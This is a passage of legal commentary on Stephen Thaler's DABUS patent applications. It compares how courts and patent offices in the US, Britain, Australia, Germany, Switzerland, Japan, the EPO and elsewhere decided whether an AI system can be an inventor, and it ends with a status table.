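The US patent office refused the applications in April 2020, and a federal trial court in Virginia upheld the refusal in 2021. Thaler appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. It ruled against him in August 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Judge Leonard Stark, writing for a unanimous panel of three, observed that the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention or "the rights, if any, of AI systems". He saw no need to "ponder these metaphysical matters" because he thought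 the statute answered the question.

Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual", or for a joint invention the "individuals", who invented or discovered something. It does not define "individual". Stark took the word's meaning from *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a US Supreme Court case about torture.

In 1995, Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Azzam Rahim, a naturalised American visiting the West Bank, and imprisoned, tortured and killed him. His relatives sued the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under a 1991 law that allows victims to sue "an individual" who commits torture on behalf of a foreign nation. The US Supreme Court held that the word covered only human beings, so the relatives could not sue organisations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that nobody in ordinary speech calls an organisation an individual.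 She also cited the Dictionary Act, which guides the reading of other federal statutes. It says that "person" includes companies "as well as individuals", and so treats the two as different. Congress can give "individual" a wider meaning, she wrote, but there must be some sign that it intended to.

Stark found no such sign in the Patent Act. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also generally requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor. Stark did not decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but he noted that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had made the statement for DABUS. The Federal Circuit had already said in 1993 and 2013 that only natural persons can be inventors, he added, although those cases were about companies and states.

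Thaler relied on another section of the Act, which says that "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. Stark agreed that "whoever" is a broad word that can include companies, but the same section requires applicants to satisfy the rest of the Act, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also cited a provision that patentability must not depend on how someone made an invention. Stark answered that this provision concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who can be an inventor. Thaler argued that patents on inventions made by AI would encourage innovation, which Stark called speculative. South Africa had granted a DABUS patent, but Stark wrote that its patent office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

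*Mohamad* supports this result less directly than Stark suggests. The justices were deciding whether "individual" covered organisations as well as people, and they had evidence of its meaning in that particular statute. One sentence of the statute used "individual" four times for the victim, who has to be human, and once for the torturer. An earlier draft had said "person", and a sponsor had changed the word to exclude companies. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the word alone could include companies, but he agreed with the outcome because of this history. Stark did not examine why Congress chose "individual" for the Patent Act in 2011, though he would probably have reached the same result anyway, given the pronouns, the oath and the earlier cases.

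*Thaler v. Vidal* also shows how one court's reasoning can spread to unrelated subjects. A footnote in Stark's opinion cites a 2019 appeals-court decision that used *Mohamad* to hold that "individual" does not include animals. A lawyer opposing an AI system's claim under any federal statute that gives rights to an "individual" can now cite cases on organisations, animals and machines. The same presumption can also protect non-humans from liability, as it did the organisations in *Mohamad*, and a statute that imposed duties only on individuals would presumably not apply to an AI system.

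### What the patent office did with the ruling

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig was among those who filed supporting or advisory briefs. The Court refused on 24 April 2023. The refusal set no precedent, but no other appeals court hears appeals from the patent office, so only the full Federal Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule on inventors. Thaler would later be in a better position in copyright, where other appeals courts can still disagree.

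Stark had expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The USPTO answered that question in February 2024 in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. A person who made a "significant contribution" to an invention could be its inventor. The office judged significance using a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. Owning an AI system was not enough alone, and giving it a problem to solve might not be, but carefully building a prompt or training a system for a specific problem could be. Thaler would probably have failed this test too, because by his own account he had not built DABUS for any particular problem.

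On 28 November 2025 the USPTO replaced its 2024 guidance with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The office now applies the *Pannu* test only when more than one human is involved. If one person worked with an AI system, examiners ask the traditional question of whether that person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite and complete idea of it. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to the new administration, since the case law had not changed, and say that the office is encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The new test as written is not obviously easier to pass, because a sole inventor who previously had to contribute significantly to the idea must now have conceived all of it.

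The two documents also describe AI differently. In 2024 the USPTO accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, and explained that *Thaler v. Vidal* placed no limit on what AI could do. The 2025 version compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and calls them "instruments used by human inventors". Stark assumed that DABUS had made the inventions by itself and decided only that the statute did not let it be the inventor, so he did not hold that AI systems are instruments. Neither document has the force of law, but examiners follow the current one, and most applicants will never read the opinion.

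In both versions the office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Someone who lets an AI system do all the inventing and then signs the form as the inventor is therefore unlikely to meet an objection, although a competitor could challenge the patent later. In practice the rule mainly stops applicants who, like Thaler, volunteer that an AI system was the inventor. An applicant can also normally use the filing date of an earlier foreign application to show that nobody else was first, but the USPTO will not accept that date if the foreign application names an AI tool as its only inventor.

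### The British judges disagree about a form

The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using the word "individual". A patent can go to the inventor, to someone who was entitled to the invention when it was made (usually an employer), or to a person who later acquired the rights of either, "and to no other person". An applicant who is not the inventor must file a statement identifying the person believed to be the inventor and indicating how the applicant got the right to the patent. If the applicant does not file this statement in time, the law treats the application as withdrawn.

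The UK patent office found Thaler's statement inadequate, and the High Court agreed in 2020. He lost again in the Court of Appeal, by two votes to one, in *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021). All three judges agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but they disagreed about what the patent office was supposed to do with his statement.

Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing thought that Thaler had neither named a person as the inventor nor given a legally possible reason why the patents should be his. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Can AI qualify as an "inventor" for the purposes of patent law?* (2021), the court found no rule of law that gives the owner of a physical thing any intangible property that the thing produces.

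Lord Justice Birss, one of Britain's leading patent judges, dissented. In his view, an applicant only had to state honestly who or what he believed the inventor was and why he claimed the patent, and Thaler had done both. Birss held that it was not the office's role to decide whether the claim was good, and that if there was no inventor in the legal sense, the office had no name to print. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys, the profession's main body, later supported this reasoning in the Supreme Court.

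Thaler came closest to winning in Britain with Birss, who would have let him pursue patents on a machine's inventions by treating the inventor's name as a detail that an application could lack. This argument did not depend on DABUS having any legal status.

### What the UK Supreme Court decided and what it set aside

The Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 2023 and dismissed it unanimously on 20 December. Lord Kitchin recognised that it was one of a number of test cases, but wrote that the court had only to interpret the 1977 Act. He treated whether inventions made autonomously by AI should be patentable, and whether the meaning of "inventor" should expand to include machines, as policy questions outside the appeal. They involved how to encourage innovation and what the public should get in return for a monopoly. He quoted Elisabeth Laing's view that if machines' inventions are to receive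 patents, the Act "will have to be amended".

He then decided three points against Thaler. The first was that an inventor must be a natural person. Since "person" in the 1977 Act often includes companies, Kitchin could not rely on the word as Stark had relied on "individual". He took the ordinary meaning of "deviser" to be a person who devises something, and cited a 2007 judgment in which Lord Hoffmann described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the idea. That case was a dispute over who was entitled to a patent and did not involve machines. As in the American cases on companies, a judge's description from an earlier case helped settle a question that nobody had raised in it.

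The second point was ownership. The UK Supreme Court held that anyone other than the inventor must get their right to a patent through an inventor, and here there was none. It also rejected the comparison with the cow and the calf, because accession concerns physical things produced by other physical things, and Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for applying it to ideas for new devices. The project's summary gives only the second reason for Thaler's loss, that accession does not apply to intangible property.

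The third point followed from the first two. Thaler had not named a person or given a valid reason for claiming the patents, so the patent office was right to treat both applications as withdrawn. Kitchin accepted that the office should not investigate an applicant's factual claims, but it had no need to here, because it had assumed that everything Thaler said was true and his claim still failed in law.

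Some of Kitchin's language goes further than the American opinion. He called DABUS a machine with no legal personality and wrote that it "is not a person at all, let alone a natural person". Lawyers arguing against other rights for AI systems will quote this. But Thaler had never claimed that DABUS was a legal person, so the court heard no argument on the question. English courts generally do not treat a point as binding if the parties assumed it without argument. In that respect the remark resembles Chief Justice Waite's in *Santa Clara*.

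### Thaler names himself

On 22 December 2023, two days after the judgment, Thaler tried the approach that Kitchin had said might have worked. He filed a form naming himself as the inventor in another pending British application, which he had split off from the international one.

The papers Thaler filed with the form still stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The patent office refused the application, and he lost again in the High Court in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge, compared the form to one on which an applicant calls himself an inventor and then explains that his employee devised the invention. An official can see that such a statement is "obviously defective" without investigating.

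Thaler's lawyers argued that nobody knew how much a human had to contribute to an AI-generated invention, so he could reasonably believe that training, using or owning DABUS was enough. They cited the 2024 American guidance and German and Swiss court decisions that had gone better for him. Tappin called these interesting but said they arose under different laws and this was not the occasion to decide how much was enough. According to the project's summary, Thaler argued in this case that he was an inventor because he had caused the inventions. The summary does not mention that the judge left the general question open and rejected the form because of what Thaler himself had written.

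Thaler also complained that the law was punishing him for honesty, since an applicant who kept quiet about the AI would have had no trouble. Tappin agreed that this was "no doubt correct". He suggested that someone might consider requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated inventions, but said it was not a matter for him.

In November the same judge refused permission to appeal, in a second High Court judgment under the same title, and called the grounds "in places incoherent or misconceived". In one ground, Thaler sought clarity on whether the patent office could consider statements he had made in other applications. Tappin had not needed to decide that question and would not permit an appeal just to clarify it. The Court of Appeal also declined to hear the case, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's summary. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) remarks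 that the September defeat was "not a total loss" for Thaler and his supporters, since they wanted court decisions about AI.

### Was it worth losing?

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes people who rarely go to court from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which fight many similar cases. Repeat players can try to shape the rules by settling cases that are likely to set a bad precedent and fighting those that are likely to set a good one, even if that costs them money in the short run. The Southern Pacific did something similar when it dropped *San Mateo* and brought a better case.

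Abbott's project represented the same client with the same arguments in 18 jurisdictions, much as a repeat player would, but it had little of the freedom to choose its cases that makes that position valuable. Every application involved the same inventions and the same admission that no human being had invented them. If the British courts rejected that case, the project had no better one to bring there. Winning in South Africa did not help in Washington either, as Stark made clear. The patent offices fit Galanter's description better. Because the courts took Thaler's facts as given, the offices obtained rulings that apply to every later applicant without having to prove anything about how DABUS worked.

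The project could have stopped after losing two to one in the Court of Appeal, where a respected judge had sided with it. Instead it appealed again and lost five to nothing. The choice to appeal is easier to criticize in hindsight. Bird & Bird's *UK Court of Appeal rejects DABUS patent application* predicted at the time that the dissent would help an appeal, and stopping would have left the refusals in place.

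In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), Douglas NeJaime draws on campaigns by gay rights advocates and by Christian conservatives to argue that a loss in court can help a movement. It can bring publicity, rally supporters, and give advocates a reason to tell legislators and the public that the courts will not solve the problem. The DABUS campaign did get attention. Six months after *Thaler v. Vidal*, the US patent office asked for public views on AI and inventorship. It received 69 written comments and held two listening sessions that more than 800 people attended. But the office had first asked for comments on AI inventions in August 2019, before any DABUS ruling, and its 2024 guidance carried out an order from President Biden, so it is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the campaign. By the end of 2025, neither Congress nor Parliament had changed its definition of an inventor.

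NeJaime's argument also works best for movements with many members who feel a defeat personally. Few people were likely to protest the refusal of a patent on a drinks container. The campaign's natural supporters are patent lawyers and companies that use AI in research, and most of those companies can avoid the problem by naming an employee as the inventor.

The obvious objection to bringing the cases so early is that a loss strengthens the existing rule. Before Thaler sued, the Federal Circuit had said that only natural persons could be inventors, but only in cases about companies and states. Now it has a holding about AI, which *Kimble* would protect if the Supreme Court ever adopted it. Advocates who sue too early usually regret not having the better evidence that comes later, but such evidence would have added little here because the judges assumed that DABUS had invented everything without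 help. No future machine could provide a stronger factual case, so a later applicant cannot escape these rulings by arguing that DABUS was primitive and that newer systems really do invent things.

The early loss on the inventor question probably did little harm. The word "individual" would have been just as great an obstacle in 2026, and no British judge at any level accepted that a machine could be an inventor. The loss on accession may prove more damaging. It was a separate ground for the British decision, and English courts generally treat each ground as binding. Strictly, the Supreme Court decided only who may apply for a patent. But the Court of Appeal's broader statement, that owning a machine does not automatically bring ownership of the intangible things it produces, could matter to businesses that have never filed a patent application, including the bitcoin miners the project used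 as an example.

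## The same application in other countries: grants, reversals and deferrals

Thaler sought patents on the container and the light in 18 jurisdictions. The inventions, the applicant and the claims about DABUS were the same nearly everywhere, so the results are close to a controlled comparison of legal systems. South Africa granted a patent without examining the invention. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, but five judges of the same court overturned his decision. German and Swiss courts required a human inventor but let Thaler name himself. Japan's courts refused the application and left any change in the law to the legislature. Most of the remaining countries have also refused it.

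The outcomes are not fully comparable, because Thaler did not request the same thing everywhere. In Australia and Japan, he never named a human inventor. In Germany and Switzerland, he asked the courts to accept his own name if they would not accept the machine's, and they did. His different requests therefore explain part of the difference in outcomes.

### South Africa's grant

South Africa's patent office published the patent on 28 July 2021, with DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. It was the first patent anywhere to name an AI system as inventor. But South Africa does not formally examine patents, as Managing IP's *DABUS* pointed out. An applicant only has to complete a filing, and others can object that the invention is old or obvious only after the grant.

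South Africa's patent office does check formalities, including the inventor's name, as the Artificial Inventor Project notes, but the official who makes that check may not have considered whether a machine can be an inventor. No judge took part, so there is no holding for South African courts to follow and no reasoning for foreign courts to adopt. If a competitor asked a South African court to cancel the patent, the judge would presumably start with the words of the statute. IPKat seems right to call the significance of the grant "overblown".

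### Australia accepts a machine inventor for eight months

Australia's patent office had treated the application as lapsed because a regulation requires applicants to give the inventor's name, which the office took to mean a human's name. On 30 July 2021, two days after the South African publication, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

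The Australian Patents Act does not define "inventor". Beach treated the word as an agent noun, a noun made from a verb to describe the person or thing that does the action. A dishwasher, for example, can be a person or a machine. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and came to mean a device when such devices appeared. He reasoned that a machine that invents something is an inventor in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nothing in the Act forbids that reading.

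Beach also relied on a recently added clause stating that the Act's object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation. He reasoned that refusing patents on a whole class of inventions would undermine that object, especially if owners of inventive machines then kept the results secret. He asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" Australian courts had already let the idea of a patentable invention evolve with technology, and he thought the idea of an inventor should evolve too.

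One of his examples came from a 2016 article by Abbott, who leads Thaler's campaign. Someone tells an AI system to design a better phone battery, and it produces a complete design. If only humans can be inventors, the first person to notice that the design is valuable might count as the inventor, even if that person is an intern or a visitor to the house.

Beach gave DABUS no rights and accepted that only a person can apply for a patent or own one. He thought the patent office had confused owning an invention with making it. Section 15 of the Act lists the people who may receive a patent, including anyone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor". Beach read "derives" broadly enough to cover someone who gets an invention from a machine, even though the machine cannot transfer ownership.

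In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, reversed his ruling on 13 April 2022. They focused on section 15, which lists who can be granted a patent. The list begins with the inventor and then covers people who get their rights through the inventor, for example by assignment. The judges read "inventor" the same way throughout the list. They reasoned that something without a legal identity cannot assign anything, so the chain of ownership has to begin with a human being. The patent statutes of 1903 and 1952 supported this reading, since both referred to an "actual inventor" who might live abroad, or die and leave a legal representative.

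This is a better reading of the section than Beach's, but parts of the argument are weaker. The five judges admitted that none of the older cases had considered a machine, so the history shows only an assumption that everyone shared and no court had ruled on. They also quoted a 2015 High Court decision that an invention must be "something brought about by human action". That case was about a gene patent, not machines, and the High Court used the phrase to separate things people make from information they find in nature.

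The judges accused Beach of deciding what policy he found desirable and then attributing it to the legislation. They said the debate about AI had "clouded consideration of the prosaic question" of what one section and one regulation meant. They still wanted the policy questions answered "with some urgency". If the law recognised machine inventors, someone would have to decide whether the patent should go to the machine's owner, the software's developer or the person who supplied the data, and whether the test for obviousness should become stricter.

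The appeal judges also rejected Beach's premise that nobody could patent what an AI system devises unless machines could be inventors. Whether a person counts as an inventor is a question of law. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code and paid the running costs, so a court might have had to consider whether that made him the inventor. No court could do so in this case because he and the patent office had formally agreed that he was not.

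The same agreement ended the case in November 2022, when three justices of the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear Thaler's appeal because the case was not suited to deciding the question. According to Allens' *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022), they were concerned that they could not explore whether Thaler was in fact the inventor. Patentology (2022) adds that the justices seemed open to finding a human inventor in such cases, or to granting someone a patent on an invention without an inventor. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case* likewise concludes that the court could have considered only whether the office was right to reject a non-human name.

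Thaler's lawyers built the case so that judges could not avoid deciding whether a machine can be an inventor. This worked in Australia's lower courts, where it led to his most favorable judgment in any country. But it also made the case too narrow for the only court that could have restored that judgment.

### Germany: the person who prompted the machine

German applicants must name the inventor and affirm that, as far as they know, nobody else was involved. Thaler's German lawyers made four requests, in order of preference. The first was to name DABUS, care of Thaler, on the form. The second was for a ruling that no inventor was necessary. The third was to name Thaler and add a sentence to the patent's description stating that DABUS had created the invention. The fourth was to name Thaler on the form and add there that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

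Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted only the last version (Bundespatentgericht, 2021), and the president of the patent office appealed. In June 2023 another panel of the court rejected Thaler's companion application for the flashing light (Bundespatentgericht, 2023), so the patent judges were divided when the container application reached Germany's highest civil court.

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed both sides' appeals on 11 June 2024 in *DABUS* (2024). It held that the inventor must be a human being, because an inventor is more than the source of an idea. German law gives the inventor the original right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, so the inventor must be able to hold rights.

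The court then explained why this need not prevent patents on inventions made with AI. A human contribution counts if it "has significantly influenced the overall success", even if it is not inventive in itself. That standard comes from ordinary disputes between co-inventors. The court declined to decide how much human contribution was enough when a machine did most of the work. Making or owning the system might be enough, or the law might require something closer to the result, such as specially training the system, starting the search, or choosing among its proposals.

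The judges were confident that a human contributor could always be found. They wrote that, as far as science currently knew, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. The sources they cited for this date from 2019 to 2023, but the claim will probably still hold for better machines, because somebody has to build a system and switch it on. As machines improve, though, the human contribution could become more remote. A court would then have to decide whether building a general-purpose system "significantly influenced" one of the many inventions it produced, a question the German judges left open.

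The rest of the decision concerns wording. The court refused a sentence in the description stating that DABUS created the invention, because it left readers unsure who the inventor was. It accepted the statement that Thaler had prompted DABUS, because this presented the machine as the means he had used. The statement was also legally irrelevant, so the office could ignore it. The verb in the original judgment, Bundesgerichtshof (2024), is *veranlasst*, which the English translation renders in different places as "prompted", "induced" and "caused".

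The court held only that an applicant may write on the form that a human inventor caused the invention to be made. The Artificial Inventor Project goes further, describing the result as a holding that a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made". In the court's words, whether Thaler really was the inventor "cannot be verified in the application procedure", because the German office does not normally check who invented what. A person who claims to be the true inventor can demand the patent from the applicant in separate proceedings. If DABUS did all the work, there is no such person, so the question may never come before a court.

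Thaler still does not have a full German patent. The court sent the application back to the patent office, which has yet to decide whether the container is new and non-obvious. The judges left open whether the use of AI could affect that decision. He has held a German utility model since 2022, a weaker right that the office registers without examining either point.

### Switzerland goes a step further

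The Swiss patent office refused to accept either DABUS or Thaler as the inventor. It considered owning the machine not enough of a contribution. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court disagreed about Thaler on 26 June 2025. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the outcome as a patentable invention and applying for the patent.

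The Swiss judges decided that Thaler qualified as the inventor, whereas the German judges had decided only what he could write when naming the inventor. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* reports that the Swiss court found his role sufficient because he had trained DABUS, supplied it with data and recognised that its output solved a technical problem. The patent office did not appeal, according to the campaign, and examination resumes with Thaler as the inventor.

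Thaler was therefore the container's inventor in Switzerland but not in Australia, where he had agreed that he was not, even though DABUS worked the same way in both places. The Swiss approach resembles the battery example that Beach found so odd, because Thaler qualified as an inventor partly by noticing that the machine had produced something useful. This is less odd when the person who notices also trained the machine, and the Swiss court required both.

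### The European Patent Office rejects the German wording

The European Patent Office grants patents for most of Europe through a single procedure. In December 2021 one of its boards of appeal held that only a human being can be an inventor under the European Patent Convention. But the board agreed with Thaler that the Convention does not limit patents to inventions made by humans. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, it also saw no reason why users or owners of AI systems could not name themselves as inventors.

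In a second European application, split off from one of the originals, Thaler named himself as inventor and attached a statement crediting DABUS with the idea, as he had in Britain. The European Patent Office refused the application, and a board of appeal agreed in February 2026. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* explains that the office does not investigate whether the named person devised the invention, but it does require a clear and unambiguous name. Thaler's attached statement contradicted the form that named him.

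During the appeal Thaler softened the attachment to state that he had "caused DABUS to conceive" the invention. The board refused this too, although the German court had accepted nearly the same sentence twenty months earlier. Some of the difference may be due to the verb, because the German form used "generate", which a tool can do, while patent lawyers use "conceive" for what an inventor does. The two bodies also read such statements differently. The German judges asked whether they could disregard the extra words, while the European board asked whether the words cast doubt on the name.

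Thaler finally offered his name with no attachment. The board accepted that this would, at first sight, have solved the problem, but he had submitted it too late. He could have submitted an acceptable form at any earlier stage by leaving DABUS out.

### Japan asks for legislation

Thaler told the Japanese patent office that the inventor was "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention". The office told him to substitute a human name. He declined, and the office dismissed the application in October 2021. He then sued, arguing that Japanese law protects inventions made by AI and that applications for such inventions do not need to name an inventor.

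The Tokyo District Court ruled against Thaler on 16 May 2024. Suzuki (2025) describes the court's reasons in *DABUS Case in Japan*. Japan's basic law on intellectual property describes inventions as products of human creative activity. The Patent Act requires the applicant's name or corporate name, but for the inventor it requires only a name of the kind that human beings have. Because an AI system is not a legal person, it cannot be the "person" who makes an invention and may obtain the patent.

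In what Suzuki calls "a very Japanese-style decision", the judges added, though they didn't have to, that Japan should design its treatment of AI inventions through a "democratic process based on public debate". They closed by urging a legislative conclusion "as soon as possible" because such inventions are important to industry.

The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) dismissed Thaler's appeal on 30 January 2025 and explained more fully why a court should not make this change. It wrote that a patent is "not a heaven-sent natural right". Patents exist only because the Patent Act creates them, and the Act creates a right to obtain one only when a human being has made the invention. Thaler argued that the Act's silence could not exclude AI inventions because nobody had imagined them when Parliament wrote it. The court concluded instead that if lawmakers had never considered AI inventions,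 they had never decided to grant patents for them.

The court also had a practical reason for deferring, which is a stronger argument than the general point that lawmakers make law. The owner of a Japanese patent can normally stop others from using the invention until 20 years after filing. The legislature might want to give inventions made by AI a different kind of protection, but a court interpreting the existing Act could only grant the usual right or refuse it. The judges cited a 2016 government report warning that machines could produce far more than people can, leaving whoever controls them with a monopoly over huge amounts of knowledge. A court hearing one dispute over a food container is badly placed to weigh that risk.

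Thaler identified a real gap in Japanese law. If Japan accepts only humans as inventors, people will put their own names on inventions that machines made. Only the person with the right to a patent can ask the patent office to cancel it on the ground that someone else took the invention, and no such person exists for a machine's invention. The court replied that examiners could still refuse an application that falsely named a human inventor, and that a company accused of infringement could raise the false name in its defence. It left the rest of the problem to the legislature.

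The government was already studying the subject before the Tokyo judgment, and a Cabinet study group published its interim views twelve days after it. The group had found no confirmed case of AI creating anything without human involvement, so it proposed to keep identifying the inventor as the person who contributed creatively to the essential part of the invention. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) reports that the government, in its intellectual property programme of June 2025, did not rule out AI inventors and asked a patent subcommittee to reach conclusions.

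### Where the other applications stand

The IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) reported on 27 July that India's patent office had refused the application. The official held that an inventor must be a natural or legally recognised person able to hold and transfer rights, and that any change would need legislation. The official also rejected the container as obvious. If other countries agree that it is obvious, they could refuse Thaler a patent even if he won every argument about inventors.

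Law360 Canada's *Canadian Intellectual Property Office rules AI cannot be inventor* reports that Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused the application on 5 June 2025. Inventorship was the only ground for refusal. Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court of Canada for declarations that DABUS is an inventor and that he owns what it produces, according to GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025). He has therefore returned to his most ambitious argument, although the more modest one succeeded in Germany and Switzerland.

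In South Korea, Thaler lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2023 and in the Seoul High Court on 16 May 2024, the same day as the Tokyo judgment. New Zealand's High Court ruled against him in March 2023, but he has permission to appeal. The refusals in China and Brazil are also under appeal, the Chinese one in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Saudi Arabia first accepted the form and later rejected it.

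The table shows the status as of December 2026. For countries with pending appeals, the latest information comes from the campaign's list of 6 March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Date | Result | Ground | Remaining appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office | July 2021 | Granted, naming DABUS | Formalities only | Patent open to objection |
| Australia | Federal Court, five judges | April 2022 | Refused | Inventor must be human | None |
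| United States | Federal Circuit | August 2022 | Refused | "Individual" means a human being | None |
| New Zealand | High Court | March 2023 | Refused | Inventor must be human | Permission to appeal granted |
| Britain | Supreme Court | December 2023 | Refused | Inventor must be human; owning DABUS gives no right to a patent | None |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court | May 2024 | Refused | No human inventor | Pending in March 2026 |
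| Germany | Federal Court of Justice | June 2024 | Thaler may be named | Human inventor required; added words irrelevant | None; examination continues |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court | January 2025 | Refused | Right to a patent arises only from a human's invention | None |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents | June 2025 | Refused | Inventor must be human | Pending in March 2026 |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court | June 2025 | Thaler accepted as inventor | He trained DABUS and recognised the result | None; examination resumes |
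| European Patent Office | Boards of appeal | December 2021 and February 2026 | Refused twice | No human named; then an ambiguous name | None |
| India | Patent office | Reported July 2026 | Refused | DABUS is not a person; container obvious | No appeal reported |
| China | Patent office | Before March 2026 | Refused | No human inventor | Beijing court case pending in March 2026 |
| Brazil | Patent office | Before March 2026 | Refused | No human inventor | Pending in March 2026 |
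| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | National authorities | Before March 2026 | Refused | No human inventor | None |
| Singapore | Patent office | – | Undecided in March 2026 | – | – |

### Why the answers differ

The courts disagree less than the varied results suggest. Every appeal court in the table that has ruled on the point requires a human inventor, and Beach is the only judge in any of these countries known to have held otherwise. The courts differ mainly on whether a person who used the machine can be named as the inventor instead.

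The outcome depends largely on what a country counts as inventing. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, and Thaler said he had not. Under the German standard, he only needed to have influenced the result significantly, and no one would check whether he had. In Australia, an inventor is someone who materially contributed to the inventive concept. Thaler might have met that test, but he had agreed that he did not.

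Countries also differ over whether an inventor must be named. The campaign reports that Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor, and that Cyprus and Monaco have said they allow a company to be one. Israel still refused the application. Dropping the naming requirement does not explain how the applicant came to own an invention that no human made, a problem Thaler's lawyers solved only in Beach's court.

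The outcome depended partly on what each office checked. South Africa accepted the DABUS application after only light checks, and the German office let Thaler's application proceed because it could not check who the inventor was. The European Patent Office does not investigate inventors either, but it checks the papers for contradictions, and Thaler's repeatedly contained them. His European application failed because he was honest about the machine's role, as his second British application had, while the same honesty did no harm in Germany.

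Judges disagreed about how to read a patent statute that does not mention machines. Beach took the omission as permission because the Act's purpose is to encourage innovation. The Japanese High Court took it as a refusal because patents exist only where legislation grants them. The German patent court, in its 2021 decision, found no gap in the law, so judges had no room to develop it. A lawyer predicting how a new country will rule could learn more from how its courts have interpreted old statutes than from what they have written about technology.

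### Whether the courts followed one another

Judges cited foreign DABUS rulings often but rarely depended on them. The five Australian judges noted that the English Court of Appeal had reached the same outcome. They agreed with important parts of its reasoning but stressed that the two countries' statutes use different words. The German Federal Court of Justice gave its own reading of German law first, then listed rulings from the European Patent Office, Britain, Australia, the United States and New Zealand, and observed that courts had almost uniformly required the inventor to be human. The Tokyo District Court mentioned, among its reasons, that many countries were cautious about treating AI as an inventor.

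Foreign rulings that helped Thaler had less effect. He told the Japanese High Court that requiring an inventor's name conflicted with the European Patent Office's reasoning. The court answered that the passage he cited was about how to interpret the European Patent Convention and gave only some of the reasons for holding that inventors must be human, so it could not settle what Japan's Patent Act requires. The American judges had given the South African grant just as little weight, and a British judge later did the same with the German and Swiss decisions.

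The rulings have therefore influenced later courts mainly through the number of countries that have refused. No judge needed that number to reach a result, but each refusal makes the next one easier to defend, and a court that now wanted to recognise a machine inventor would have to explain why it stood alone. If Beach's decision had survived until 2024, the German list would have included a serious exception. The order of the cases therefore has some influence, even between countries whose courts don't bind each other.

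### What the rulings assume about AI

Thaler told Managing IP in 2021 that DABUS is "sentient and develops ideas". None of the leading decisions accepted or tested that claim. Beach came closest to discussing it but chose not to. He declined to define artificial intelligence, set aside "any possible embodiment of awareness, consciousness or sense of self", and said he would avoid anthropomorphising the algorithms. He also doubted Thaler's description of DABUS as autonomous and thought "semi-autonomous" more accurate. But his decision still depended on a view about machines, because one of his reasons was that some inventions have no human inventor.

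The German court took the opposite view of the facts, writing that human beings always prepare or influence such systems. This helped it conclude that asking applicants to name a human inventor was reasonable and did not violate the constitutional protection of property. If someone proved that an invention had no significant human contributor, that part of the reasoning would fail, but the requirement of a human inventor would remain because it rests on the inventor's ability to hold rights.

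In *AI-assisted inventions*, Balsters interprets the Swiss decision as resting on the view that an inventor must be conscious and that AI is not. That would make it the only ruling here based on something a machine lacks in fact rather than something the law has not given it, and the one most relevant to moral status. But the court did not mention consciousness in its press release, and reported only that an application must name a natural person. The outcome for Thaler would have been the same on either ground.

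In Japan, as in Britain, Thaler claimed the invention as the fruit of something he owned. The High Court answered that an AI "is not subject to ownership because it is not a tangible object". Ownership in the strict sense covers only physical things in Japanese civil law, so the court was classing DABUS with other intangible things. It accepted that the user of an AI system may have property rights of another kind. But the sentence is easy to misread, and an advocate could quote it as authority that nobody can own an AI system, much as later judges quoted the headnote in *Santa Clara*.

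Several rulings rely on a machine's lack of legal capacity. DABUS cannot hold or assign a right, so no one can derive the right to a patent from it. A legislature could remove this obstacle by giving AI systems legal personality. The Indian reasoning accepts a "legally recognized person" as well as a natural one, so it might then allow a machine to be an inventor. The Australian, German and Japanese holdings would not change, because they require the inventor to be a human being. Companies in those countries have long had legal personality without becoming inventors.

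## The copyright claim for a picture made by a machine

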